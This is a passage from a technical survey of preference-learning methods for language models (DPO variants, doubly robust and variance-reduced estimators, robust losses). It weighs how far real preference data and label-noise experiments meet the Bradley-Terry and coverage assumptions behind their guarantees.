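Only Nash learning picks the response that a majority prefers in every comparison. IPO and the density-ratio methods favour B, as the Bradley-Terry fit does, because B has the highest average win rate. Dropping the Bradley-Terry model is therefore not enough for a developer who wants the response that beats every alternative.

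### Using a second model to correct the first

Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate total preference with two models, a preference model ĝ and an estimate of the policy that produced the data. Their method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), borrows from the statistics of medical trials. In a version simplified to one response per comparison, it estimates how often a policy's responses win as

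E_π[ĝ] + E_data[ŵ · (label − ĝ)],

where the label is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and ŵ is the estimated ratio of the policy's probability for a response to its probability in the data. The first term is the preference model's prediction. The second uses the labels to correct it.

Let g and w be the true values. With unlimited labels, the error of the estimate is exactly

E_data[(ŵ − w) · (g − ĝ)].

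The error is zero if either model is correct, which makes the method doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, their errors are multiplied together. For example, if ŵ is off by up to 20% everywhere and ĝ by up to 0.1, the error is at most 0.02, whereas using the preference model alone could give an error of 0.1.

Without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that the total preference of the trained policy is below that of the best policy in the class by at most a constant times

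β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ · ‖ĝ − g‖,

where v measures the complexity of the policy class and ‖·‖ is a root mean squared error. The ratio of any policy in the class to the reference must be bounded, so the theorem needs all-policy coverage. The bound also contains β, so it only goes to zero if the developer weakens the KL penalty as the data grow, which allows the policy to move further from the data.

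For language models, the product of the two errors may not be small. If the estimated reference policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability that is 1% too high, its probability for the whole response is 7.3 times the correct value. The reference policy's error can then be larger than 1, so multiplying by it increases the preference model's error instead of reducing it.

Xu, Ye and colleagues also clip large ratios to keep training stable, which weakens the correction for responses that are much more likely under the policy than in the data. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.001 in the data and 0.5 under the policy, and ĝ overstates its chance of winning by 0.3. The preference model's prediction is then 0.15 too high. The correct ratio of 500 removes the whole error, but a ratio clipped at 10 leaves 0.147 of it.

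Their evaluation experiment confirms the basic property. They estimated how often a trained policy beat its reference policy on film reviews, where the true value was 0.681. In one condition they replaced ĝ with random numbers, and in another they used the wrong reference policy. The estimate's error became small as the sample grew if either ĝ or the reference policy was correct, but it barely fell beyond 800 comparisons if both were wrong.

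A related method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), has the narrower aim of making the fit vary less from sample to sample. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the usual Bradley-Terry reward or DPO policy and add a more flexible preference model. They subtract the loss that this second model predicts on the observed pairs, and add the loss it predicts on new pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy is known, the two terms cancel on average, so the fit converges to the same answer as it would without them, but with less variance.

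The expected regret of VRPO is, to leading order,

regret of the best misspecified fit + a term that depends on the variance.

VRPO reduces the second part and leaves the first unchanged. If no score explains the preferences, it converges to the same wrong score as ordinary fitting. "Robust" here means only that the method performs better with limited data under misspecification. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward class contains the true reward, the reduction in variance disappears in large samples.

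### What robustness costs when nothing is wrong

A common objection to robust methods is that they perform worse when the violation they protect against is absent. The calculations support this for several methods. If rDPO assumes an error rate of 10% and the labels are clean, it turns a true gap of 1 into 1.32, and its expected loss on pairs with a true gap above 2.2 has no lower bound. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues ran DPO on clean labels, but not rDPO with a positive assumed error rate q, so their experiments don't measure how much worse rDPO performs when the labels are clean.

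IPO can lose much more reward when the Bradley-Terry model holds, because win probabilities can't exceed 1. Suppose the reference policy gives a response with a reward of 0 in 98% of cases, and responses with rewards of 5 and 10 in 1% each. Both better responses nearly always beat the common one, so their average win probabilities against the reference policy are 0.979 and 0.995. With β = 0.1, IPO makes the best response only 1.2 times as likely as the second-best, while RLHF makes it e⁵⁰ times as likely.

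Takahashi and colleagues compared the density-ratio methods with DPO on ordinary preference data. DPO received the two responses to each prompt as a pair, while DDRO and RDRO received them separately, each with a label of preferred or not preferred. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for response length:

| Base model | DPO | DDRO | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
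| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.4% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 10.1% | 12.5% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 16.0% | 17.3% | 17.1% |

DPO did better on both Qwen models and worse on both Llama models. Converging without a Bradley-Terry assumption therefore gave no consistent advantage, although DPO also benefited from training on the pairs.

The evidence for DRPO is also mixed. GPT-4o preferred DRPO's summaries of Reddit posts to rDPO's in 65% of comparisons and to IPO's in 98.5%. Xu, Ye and colleagues think the wrong reference policy in this task probably weakened DPO and its variants. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat RLHF in 57% of comparisons but was about as good as DPO. DRPO did better with a more general preference model.

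The test of VRPO is the most direct, because Ye and colleagues generated the labels for their film-review task from a Bradley-Terry model. With an accurate preference model and reference policy, VRPO reached an expected reward of around 0.95 out of 1 at most sampling temperatures. Its reward fell below 0.8 when both were wrong. A version that used DPO's own fitted reward as the second model also beat DPO, although the theory predicts no difference in large samples. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO had fitted the preferences poorly.

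On the dialogue data, GPT-4o-mini rated VRPO's responses better than DPO's in about 80% of comparisons. For this data, Ye and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with a hinge loss because the logistic loss made VRPO's gradients explode. DPO with the same hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the change of loss alone doesn't explain the gain. Lower variance may not fully explain it either, since VRPO also trains on the second model's judgments of new responses, which give it information beyond the original dataset.

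## How far real preference data and trained models meet the assumptions

A measurement helps to apply a guarantee only if it is in the units that the guarantee uses. The bound for preferences that no single score explains needs the triangle-curl. A correction for wrong labels needs the share of labels that errors have reversed, and the bound for unfinished training needs the gap between the final loss and its minimum. Researchers mostly publish other numbers, such as cycle rates, agreement rates and ranking accuracy. Some of these convert into a violation size, while others show only that an assumption is false. (Coverage is easier, because the KL divergence of a trained policy gives a lower limit on it directly.)

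### Cycles in the choices of language-model judges

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to choose between responses, both to label training data and to compute win rates. Most of the available cycle rates come from these model judges because they are cheap enough to use on every pair among three responses.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had sets of three models answer the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. They had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, then averaged the probabilities it gave to each choice. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three newer judges on long answers to open-ended questions, asking for each judgment three times and taking the majority.

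| Judge | Responses compared | Share of triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three models far apart in quality | 3.98% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three models of similar quality | 8.45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval, four sets of three models | 20.87–22.86% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Long-form answers | 15.3% |

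A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell the answers apart and chose mostly by their position in the prompt. The rates from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if one answer wins or loses both of the first two comparisons, since the last comparison then can't complete a cycle. If their rates leave out these triples, as their examples suggest, coin flips would produce a cycle in 50% of the rest. They also don't give the number of triples. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe current models.

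The cycles show that no single score reproduces these judges' choices. To capture smaller violations, Xu, Ruis and colleagues also compared the preference probability for each pair in a triple with the one that the other two pairs imply under the Bradley-Terry model. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two distributions are. The average was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These averages can't be used directly in the bound of Wills and colleagues, but anyone with the underlying probabilities could compute the triangle-curl by adding up the log-odds around each triple.

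The result might not be very useful, because language-model judges tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.999. Its ranking is consistent, but the log-odds around the triangle sum to 6.9. If each draw picks the three responses equally often, the triangle-curl bound allows an excess risk of 0.44, whereas scores of 4.6, 0 and −4.6 achieve 0.003. For such a judge, fitting a score and measuring the excess risk directly would be better.

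Averaging preferences over prompts can hide cycles. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. This is reassuring for leaderboards, which need only one overall ranking. But a reward model has to score the responses to each prompt, so the rates in the table are the relevant ones for reward learning.

### Why most human datasets cannot reveal a cycle

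Most human preference datasets contain one comparison per prompt, so they have no triangles to check. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove a more general result in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. If the comparisons form a tree, connecting the items without any loop, some set of scores reproduces every observed average exactly, so the paper's test statistic is zero whatever the true preferences are.

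An annotator who ranks four responses, as InstructGPT's annotators did, can't produce a cycle, because a ranking is already an order. Cycles can still appear, but only in the combined rankings of several annotators.

Even with a full triangle of comparisons, one label per pair says little. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with A's reward 1 above B's and B's 1 above C's. Three independent labels then form a cycle 12.7% of the time, purely by chance. The direction of the cycles is more informative than their frequency. With independent labels,

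The frequency with which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, divided by the frequency with which all three comparisons go the other way, equals the exponential of the sum of the log-odds around the triangle.

Labels comparing three responses can form a cycle in two directions, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions are equally likely, so the ratio of their probabilities is always 1. If each response instead beats the next with probability 2/3, the ratio is 8, although the overall rate of cycles is only 33%, not far above the 25% expected from coin flips. Measuring the ratio requires many labels on the same three responses, because a cycle's direction on one prompt can't be matched to a direction on another.

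By a rough calculation, a developer needs about 25 labels on each of the three pairs to detect the 2/3 cycle with a probability of 80%, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. A weaker cycle, with probabilities of 0.55, takes about 260 labels per pair. Estimating the size of the violation is harder than detecting it. With 25 labels per pair, the estimated sum of log-odds for the 2/3 cycle is 2.1, give or take 1.4. Squaring the estimate also adds its sampling variance to the result, on average. If people are evenly split on all three pairs, so that the true sum is zero, 100 labels per pair still give an average squared sum of about 0.12, as large as the true squared sum for a cycle with probabilities of 0.53. The estimator of triangle-curl that Wills and colleagues leave to future work will have to subtract this bias.

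Statisticians have tools that could be adapted to preference data. Singh and Davidov add up the squared differences between the observed averages and those implied by the best-fitting scores, then calculate how large this total would be by chance. When every pair of items is compared equally often, the smallest average squared inconsistency their test can detect shrinks in proportion to the number of items. A developer could therefore spread labels over many responses to one prompt instead of collecting hundreds on each pair. Their main results are for numerical outcomes, with an extension to yes-or-no choices, and they found persistent cycles among teams in basketball results. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) handles yes-or-no comparisons directly. It splits the log-odds into a part from scores and a part from cycles,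 using the same theory as triangle-curl. This would give the size of the violation with a margin of error, but only for a dataset whose comparisons form loops.

### What human data show about a single score

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which designers judge AI-generated graphics, tests why raters disagree by checking whether the majority preferences among four designs for each prompt contain a cycle. If five raters ranked the designs at random, 21.1% of prompts would have a cycle. A lower rate suggests that the raters share a ranking but apply it noisily, and a higher rate suggests factions with different but consistent tastes.

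The 21.1% also shows that a cycle rate does not measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Raters who choose at random are equally likely to pick either item in a pair, so their true preferences satisfy the model exactly and have zero triangle-curl. All of their cycles come from having only five raters. The test can still distinguish structured preferences from random choice. The data also concern graphics, not text.

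Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined every case in the Chatbot Arena data where one model beat a second by majority and the second beat a third. A Bradley-Terry ranking kept all three in that order in 77.29% of these cases, compared with 56.67% in another dataset, SLAM.

The remaining 22.71% in Chatbot Arena differs from the cycle rate because a cycle of three models counts as three such cases, one for each starting point, and a ranking can preserve only one of them. If voters had compared all the models with each other, cycles in 14.7% of the triples would account for every failure, so the true share can't be higher than that. It is lower if the ranking also misplaced models that form no cycle. For SLAM, the same calculation gives a limit of 38%, which is too high to be useful because coin flips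 would produce fewer cycles. Like the averages in Xu, Ruis and colleagues' study, these results are about models, not the responses to one prompt.

Dong and colleagues come closest to measuring the quantity in the theorems. They used people's ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and comparisons of language models' answers in two-turn conversations (MT-Bench). They grouped the items using increasingly detailed embeddings from pretrained sentence encoders and fitted one score to each group. In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding became more detailed.

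When the embedding separates all the responses, the agreement lost by using the best score equals the excess risk that no scalar reward can remove, so it can serve in a theorem as the size of the violation. Dong and colleagues show this loss only as curves and don't report cycle rates. Their curves for DPO come from a fixed policy, so they don't show how DPO training affects the loss or the cycle rate.

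Sampling noise is a more serious problem for MT-Bench, which has about 3,300 expert judgments of six models' answers to 80 questions, or about 1.4 judgments per pair of answers in each turn. If people are evenly split on each pair among three answers, and each pair gets one label, a quarter of such triples form a cycle by chance. Treating the labels as the true preferences gives even the best score for a cyclic triple an excess loss of 0.69 per pair, so the average agreement cost appears to be 0.17 when it is actually zero. A real cycle with probabilities of 2/3 has an agreement cost of only 0.057 per pair. Sampling noise could also make the agreement cost rise with the detail of the embedding, because smaller groups have fewer labels. Jester and Sushi have many more people judging the same items, so their curves are better evidence of real disagreement. Any cycles in either dataset must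 come from pooling, since one person's ratings or rankings can't form a cycle.

### What no number of separate pairs can show

Pairwise data can also satisfy the single-score assumption perfectly without showing how people differ. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each person's utilities for a set of responses are drawn jointly from a normal distribution. The utilities may be correlated, so that people who like one response also tend to like another. They prove that for any three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions give identical pairwise preference probabilities.

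A simplified example shows why. In one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so all three responses get equal fitted scores and the triangle-curl is zero. But if people chose their favourite of the three, nobody in the first population would choose B, while a third of the second would.

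Asking people for the best of three responses solves the problem in principle. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such choices determine the means and correlations of the utilities, apart from shifts and scaling that never affect a choice. Their guarantee for finite data is too loose to help with planning, because the number of observations it requires includes a factor of γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the least common order of any three responses. There are six orders, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. A separate lower bound shows only that the number of observations must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of responses.

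The impossibility result applies when only the probabilities for separate pairs are known. A dataset that records who gave each label contains more information. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second only a third of those who prefer A to B do. A developer could therefore detect the difference by giving each annotator several related pairs, without asking anyone to pick the best of three. Raheja and Pochhi describe a similar result by Qin and colleagues, who prove that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mixture of annotator types.

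The same ambiguity arises when a language model makes the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's cyclic preferences may come from switching between several internally consistent orders. For example, suppose a model uses the order A, B, C half the time and B, C, A the other half. It always prefers B to C, but is evenly split between A and B and between A and C. Sampling each pair once then gives a cycle a quarter of the time, although neither order contains one. Modeling the two orders separately would fix this, whereas a larger reward model with one score per response would still have to average them.

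### Agreement between annotators

OpenAI reported in the InstructGPT paper (2022) that the annotators who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. Both rates fall between the 65% and 87% that Rafailov and colleagues found for summaries.

An agreement rate of 72.6% has at least three possible explanations. If all pairs were alike, each of these would produce it:

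- Everyone follows the same Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1.6, and there are no errors.
- Everyone prefers the same response, but 16% of labels are wrong.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of people really do prefer the other response.

These cases require different training. The ordinary DPO loss is right for the Bradley-Terry case, and rDPO with an error rate of 16% is right for the case with wrong labels. In the last case, the labels contain no errors to correct, so rDPO would only erase the minority's view.

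Repeat consistency, or how often an annotator gives the same answer when asked again, would distinguish some of these explanations. Annotators would always repeat their answer in the two-group case, but only 72.6% of the time under Bradley-Terry randomness or wrong labels, assuming they don't remember their earlier answer. Repeat consistency can't distinguish the latter two because both produce independent answers with the same probabilities. The agreement figures above compare different people, so they are consistent with all three explanations.

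Agreement between annotators puts an upper limit on the error rate. If errors reverse every label independently with the same probability p, two annotators agree at most 1 − 2p(1 − p) of the time, whatever the true preferences are. An agreement rate of 72.6% therefore limits p to at most 16%, and 77.3% limits it to at most 13%. Under rDPO's sample-size formula, 16% wrong labels would require at most 2.2 times as many comparisons as clean labels. These limits don't give a safe value for the error rate that rDPO assumes, because on pairs where people nearly always agree, the assumed rate has to stay below the true one, which could be close to zero.

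The assumption that every label has the same chance of being wrong is also doubtful, at least when a language model supplies the labels. On a test set of about 1,400 pairs, Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the human choice 69% of the time. In its 419 disagreements with people, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose the longer answer more often, by 248 to 184, as did Llama 4 Scout by a smaller margin, 232 to 199. If people chose long and short answers about equally often, random errors at a single rate would rarely produce a split as uneven as GPT-4o's. These counts suggest that the assumption is false for GPT-4o, and that a correction would need separate error rates for long and short answers.

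The human choices in that comparison aren't all direct judgments either. About 70% of the sample from which Jahan and colleagues drew their tests comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the preference labels are based on votes. An answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than another but has a higher score. This rules out the advantage of being posted first, but the label still depends on who voted and what they read. An agreement rate between paid annotators can't be applied to these labels.

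### Whether trained models rank the preferred response higher

Theorems about the minimum of the loss don't apply directly to a model whose training stopped short of it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. For most of the preference-trained models tested, this ranking accuracy was below 60% on common preference datasets. The models also fell well short of the accuracy that the paper estimated perfect training would give.

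The accuracy in Wills and colleagues' theorem measures change relative to the reference policy, so it differs from ranking accuracy. They suggest that the reference model's influence may explain part of the gap that Chen and colleagues found.

Newer results support this explanation. Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated that the RLHF-optimal policy put 45.5% of pairs in the wrong order, so a model that minimised the loss perfectly would have a ranking accuracy of only 54.5% on that dataset. The best achievable accuracy therefore depends heavily on the size of the reward gaps relative to the reference policy's own preferences, and on the method used to estimate those gaps. A ranking accuracy below 60% doesn't by itself show that training stopped too early.

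The accuracy of just under 70% that Jahan and colleagues report for their judges measures a different ability from Chen and colleagues' result, though Jahan and colleagues describe it as slightly higher. The judges read both answers and say which is better, whereas Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities of producing each answer. A model can be a good judge of answers that it would rarely write, so the judges' scores aren't evidence that newer models have closed the gap.

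The theorems depend on ε, the amount by which the final training loss exceeds its minimum. Developers can bound ε from both sides using their own training logs. Because the DPO loss is never negative, ε is at most the final loss. This upper bound is usually too weak to help, since a loss of 0.5 or more leaves the accuracy bound at 100 percentage points. A longer run gives a lower bound. If one run stops at a loss of 0.55 and a longer run of the same model reaches 0.45, then ε was at least 0.10 for the first. A long run that brings the loss close to zero makes ε small, but on noisy labels it does so by fitting the label errors, which increases the statistical error in the same accuracy bound.

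### Preferred responses that become less probable

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred response less probable during training. In a simple case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In another experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

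The preferred response's probability can fall even when the assumptions hold, as Song and colleagues' simulation showed. The closed-form solution lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β · log Z(x), and both responses in a pair can be below that level.

The size of the fall in a response's probability is also a poor measure of the harm. A long response starts with a tiny total probability, so even removing all of it frees almost no probability for other responses. The refusal rate fell because training also changed the probabilities of many responses outside the dataset, which the loss on the compared pairs doesn't measure. To find such a shift, a developer has to sample from the trained model and check its responses, as Razin and colleagues did with refusals.

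## Experiments that break an assumption on purpose

It is hard to measure how far real preference data depart from an assumption, but researchers can create a departure of known size and measure what it costs. Hong and colleagues did this for demonstrations, by making simulated players' beliefs gradually less accurate. For preference training, the design has five steps:

1. Choose a reward function and treat it as the true reward.
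2. Generate labels from it that satisfy every assumption of the theorem.
3. Violate one assumption by a chosen amount and leave everything else unchanged.
4. Train, and measure the true reward of the trained policy's responses.
5. Repeat with several violation sizes, including zero, and several random seeds, then plot the loss in true reward against the violation size.

The slope of the curve near zero violation estimates the amplification factor in that setting. A loss that stays large as the violation shrinks would be evidence against the stability premise. If the curve rises above a theoretical bound drawn on the same plot, either the proof is wrong or the experiment accidentally violated another assumption.

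### The expected shape depends on the measure

Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1, β is 1, the reference policy is even, and errors reverse some of the labels at random. With unlimited labels, DPO gives:

| Labels reversed | Probability of A | Loss in expected reward | Loss in the KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.092 | 0.020 |
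| 30% | 0.592 | 0.139 | 0.045 |

The loss in expected reward grows in proportion to the share of reversed labels, while the loss in the regularised objective grows roughly with the square of that share. Accuracy on the pair doesn't change until errors reverse half of the labels, when the order flips. The same violation can therefore produce a straight line, a curve that starts flat, or a jump, so an experiment tests a bound only if it plots the quantity that the bound limits.

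### Why a higher benchmark score does not test a theorem

Papers more often use a theorem to motivate a new method, train a model with it on ordinary data and report a higher benchmark score. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. It reports the highest mean win rate among robust methods over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and leaves the method's theoretical properties to future work. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) deliberately breaks an assumption by reversing 10% or 20% of the labels before training Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it still measures the result by win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

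These experiments are useful for choosing a method but are weak evidence for a theorem, because a method can outperform others for reasons its theory doesn't cover, as may be the case for AuxDPO.

### Reversing labels at several rates

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) ran the most informative recent experiment on reversed labels, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight when the model strongly disagrees with the label. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback and reversed up to 30% of the labels at random, with three seeds per rate. An 8-billion-parameter reward model then compared each policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the original labels. rDPO and cDPO were given the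 true rate of reversed labels.

| Method | 0% reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO's win rate falls by 4.1, 8.3 and 15.5 points. The loss is proportional up to 20%, as the calculation for expected reward predicts, and somewhat larger than proportional at 30%. The extra loss at 30% could be chance, since there were only three seeds.

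Part of DPO's 15.5-point drop may come from stronger regularisation, which a developer could undo by lowering β. When reward gaps are small, reversing a share p of the labels multiplies the fitted gaps by about 1 − 2p. With enough data, DPO then gives nearly the same policy as it would on clean labels with β divided by 1 − 2p. With 30% of labels reversed, this is like raising β from the experiment's 0.01 to 0.025. A run on clean labels with β = 0.025 would show how much of the drop comes from this effect.

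For rDPO with a known error rate p, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' regret bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p), which is 1.25, 1.67 and 2.5 at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. rDPO's win rate falls by 0.6, 3.4 and 10.0 points at the same rates. Both worsen faster as the error rate rises, but the sizes of the changes can't be compared because win rate and regret are different measures.

The results for PLC-DPO and RW-DPO show that a win rate can't confirm how a method works. Both beat DPO even when no labels had been reversed, so at least part of their advantage doesn't come from correcting reversed labels. Luo and colleagues also measured how much of each method's correction went to the reversed labels. At the three reversal rates, the share was 10%, 20% and 30% for PLC-DPO, exactly what correcting pairs at random would give, and 26%, 43% and 51% for RW-DPO. Despite this difference, the two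 methods have almost the same average win rate.

In a linear model, RW-DPO provably finds the direction of the true reward and nearly all the reversed labels if reward gaps grow with the dataset and the initial fit already points in nearly the right direction. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover the settings they used for the language model.

Another theorem in the paper shows why reversed labels are so hard to find. If half of the labels are reversed and a pair has a reward gap of 1, even someone who knows the true reward exactly would misjudge whether that pair's label is reversed 27% of the time. The paper's condition for identifying every reversed label among 19,852 labels requires reward gaps above about 9.9, where people agree 99.995% of the time. In the language-model experiment, RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the others.

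### Why other noise studies found little or no loss

Studies that measure a reward model's accuracy often find no change when an assumption is broken. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), randomly reversing preference labels left accuracy unchanged up to a threshold, but moved the predicted probabilities towards 0.5. The theory predicts both results, because random reversals shrink the gaps between the responses' fitted rewards but preserve their order.

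The threshold could reflect the size of the dataset rather than a real discontinuity. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' formula implies that training on labels with 30% errors takes about six times as many comparisons as training on clean ones. A dataset with more than six times the comparisons needed for clean training would show little loss at 30%, while a smaller dataset would show a loss at much lower error rates.

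*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern with graded labels, which record how strongly someone prefers a response. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, was 0.843 without noise and between 0.808 and 0.846 with noise that shifted the grades. As more labels were replaced with random ones, accuracy fell gradually, reaching 0.532 when all labels were random. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

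A reward model can become more dangerous to optimise without losing accuracy. In 2023, *AlpacaFarm* trained reward models on simulated annotators' choices with 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels reversed. It then generated n responses and kept the one with the highest fitted reward (best-of-n sampling). Label noise caused most of the over-optimisation. The harm from wrong labels therefore depends on how strongly the policy optimises the reward as well as on the share of labels that are wrong, and a single curve at one setting may not show this.

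Results for cDPO are mixed. It did worse than DPO in Luo and colleagues' experiment and in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review task. But in *CompassDPO* (2026), which reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, performance declined more slowly with cDPO and rDPO than with DPO. One possible reason is that cDPO's extra shrinkage of reward gaps helps a policy that would otherwise overfit, but hurts one that has moved too little from the reference policy.

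Results from outside preference learning are less reassuring. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. It found no safe threshold for noise and reported measurable losses at moderate levels such as 20–30%. Even 10% noise shortened the models' reasoning by 76 tokens. If a reward model's accuracy stays steady as noise increases, that is therefore no reason to expect other kinds of training to tolerate the same noise.

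### Errors that point in one direction

Random reversals are about the mildest kind of labelling error, because they push the fit towards indifference and not towards any particular wrong answer. Luo and colleagues compared them with systematic errors in simulations with a linear reward. In one condition, they reversed labels at random. In the other, the chance of a reversal depended on a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. They averaged over rates from 10% to 40%, twelve settings and 100 repetitions. The table gives the angle between the fitted and the true reward weights, and the size of the total error relative to the true weights:

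| Fit | Angle, random errors | Angle, systematic errors | Relative error, random errors | Relative error, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9° | 9° | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| DPO | 22° | 34° | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| rDPO | 22° | 34° | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| RW-DPO | 22° | 32° | 0.381 | 0.526 |

Systematic errors turned the fitted reward about twice as far beyond the 9° that comes from limited data. rDPO reduced the relative error but didn't improve the angle, because correcting for a single error rate mostly restores the size of the reward gaps. A developer could do much the same by changing β. A wrong angle means the reward assigns value to the wrong things, and changing β can't fix that.

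In the simulations with no reversed labels, rDPO was less accurate than the other methods, with a relative error of 0.445 compared with 0.162 for DPO and 0.178 for RW-DPO.

In experiments with language models, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reversed preference labels with a probability that depended on features of the pair, such as length. The performance of DPO and SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, fell rapidly as the share of reversed labels rose, while cDPO, rDPO and another robust method held up moderately well. The paper's own method, which models how the probability of a reversal depends on those features, performed best. This is the most favourable case for such a method, since the errors depend on features it can use.

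A simulation makes it easy to control the size of a systematic error. In *ABC-Align* (2026), a teacher labels pairs using the true weights of 20 features plus an error equal to μ times a random unit vector. The true weights have a length of about 4.5. With μ = 2, the teacher's weights typically point about 24° away from the true ones, and it ranks about 13% of pairs in the wrong order. As the data grows, the fitted direction converges to the teacher's. If 13% of the labels were instead reversed at random, the fitted direction in this simulation would converge to the true one. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the violation unless the errors are known to be random.

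### Noise that leaves the Bradley-Terry model intact

Some experiments with very noisy labels don't violate the Bradley-Terry model at all. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much true reward a developer can gain from a given number of comparisons. Their theory treats the rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, the gain is at most

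s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2aM))),

where a is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large enough, the gain should grow like √(log M). This is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets of different sizes. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest true reward for any n. In the noisy condition, which they ran for the two smaller models, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, so 33.6% of the labels favoured the response with the lower true reward.

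The predicted trend persisted when noise was added. For the smallest model, a curve of the form a₀ + b · √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward without noise and 95.1% with it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. Replacing best-of-n sampling with a reweighting that imitates KL-regularised training gave similar results.

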